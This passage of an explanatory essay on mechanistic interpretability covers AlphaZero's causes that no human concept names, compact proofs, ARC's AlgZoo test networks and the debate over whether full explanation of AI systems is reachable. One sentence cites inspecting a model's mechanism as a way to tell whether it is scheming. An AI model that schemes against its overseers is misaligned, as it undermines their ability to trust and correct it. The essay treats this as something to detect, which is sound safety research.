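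The comparison also shows that simplicity depends on the measure used. The coset explanation is easier to put into words, but the longer one makes a useful short proof possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the right measure is an open question. Preferring explanations with few parts could lead researchers to discard a real but untidy cause, so the virtues are better for choosing between explanations than for showing that one is complete.

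### Causes nobody has found

A researcher can swap Texas for California only after finding the activity that represents each state. Similarly, editing the text that an autoencoder produces from an activation can test a factor only if the text mentions it. If AlphaZero's choice depends on something that people have no concept for, nobody will think to test it by name.

Such a factor can still show up as a remainder. It lowers the share of behaviour that survives a sufficiency test, and in a replacement model it may end up in the error nodes. But the size of the remainder doesn't show whether it is noise, a familiar concept that the tools missed, or the idea that makes the engine better than people.

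A small remainder can also be misleading. Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 positions AlphaZero plays the move experts would choose, and in the other 50 it plays a better one. A circuit built only from human concepts might reproduce all of the 950 moves and none of the 50. It would score 95 percent without explaining anything about why the engine is superhuman. As in tests of prediction, researchers would need to score those 50 positions separately.

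Researchers could also change the activity that the explanation doesn't name. For example, they could keep the named parts as they are, replace all other activity with activity from another position, and record where AlphaZero's move changes. Changes would show where the explanation is insufficient, although some moves might change only because the replacement produces an unnatural combination. The results could help users identify similar positions where they shouldn't rely on the explanation, even if nobody can say what is missing.

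Compact proofs are also hard to apply to superhuman systems because they need an exact definition of the right answer. People may be unable to give one for a medical diagnosis or a strategic decision, and without it a proof can't guarantee that the system's answer is right.

### Is a full explanation within reach?

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for explanations that leave out nothing important. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues for trying. One reason it gives is that looking at a model's mechanism can distinguish between hypotheses that behaviour alone may not, for example about whether the model is scheming. Another is that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future systems if people know why it works.

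The post also cites progress since 2022, when an explanation of the task about Mary and John involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't cover the network's other main components. Newer work explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The post acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers trained the newer models from scratch to be easier to interpret. It also concedes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise.

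A commenter on the post replied that people can't fully understand AI systems, because the systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve this, because a perfect answer would also have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would make it wrong. Self-repair and parts that work against the right answer make even approximate arguments hard in practice. The commenter still supports much of the research but would judge it by its practical uses.

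Results from very small networks suggest that full explanation is a long way off. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases. The largest one that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 weights, while the Leela chess network has 240 million. ARC argues that networks with a few hundred weights probably need to become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand large language models.

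ARC's standard for an explanation is lower than a proof but still demanding. Researchers must estimate the network's average error from its structure, without running it on sample inputs. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposes that this estimate should be at least as accurate as one from sampling that uses the same amount of computation. A sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000, but a good explanation based on the weights might still reveal it. Hilton says that matching the accuracy of sampling can be surprisingly hard even for tiny networks. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet" but is excited about its chances.

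The commenter's objection is convincing if one person has to be able to understand the full explanation, but neither ARC's estimates nor compact proofs require that. If AI systems learn to write compact proofs about large networks, a computer could check them, much as Lean checks mathematical proofs. People could then rely on the guarantee, though they might not understand the explanation behind it.
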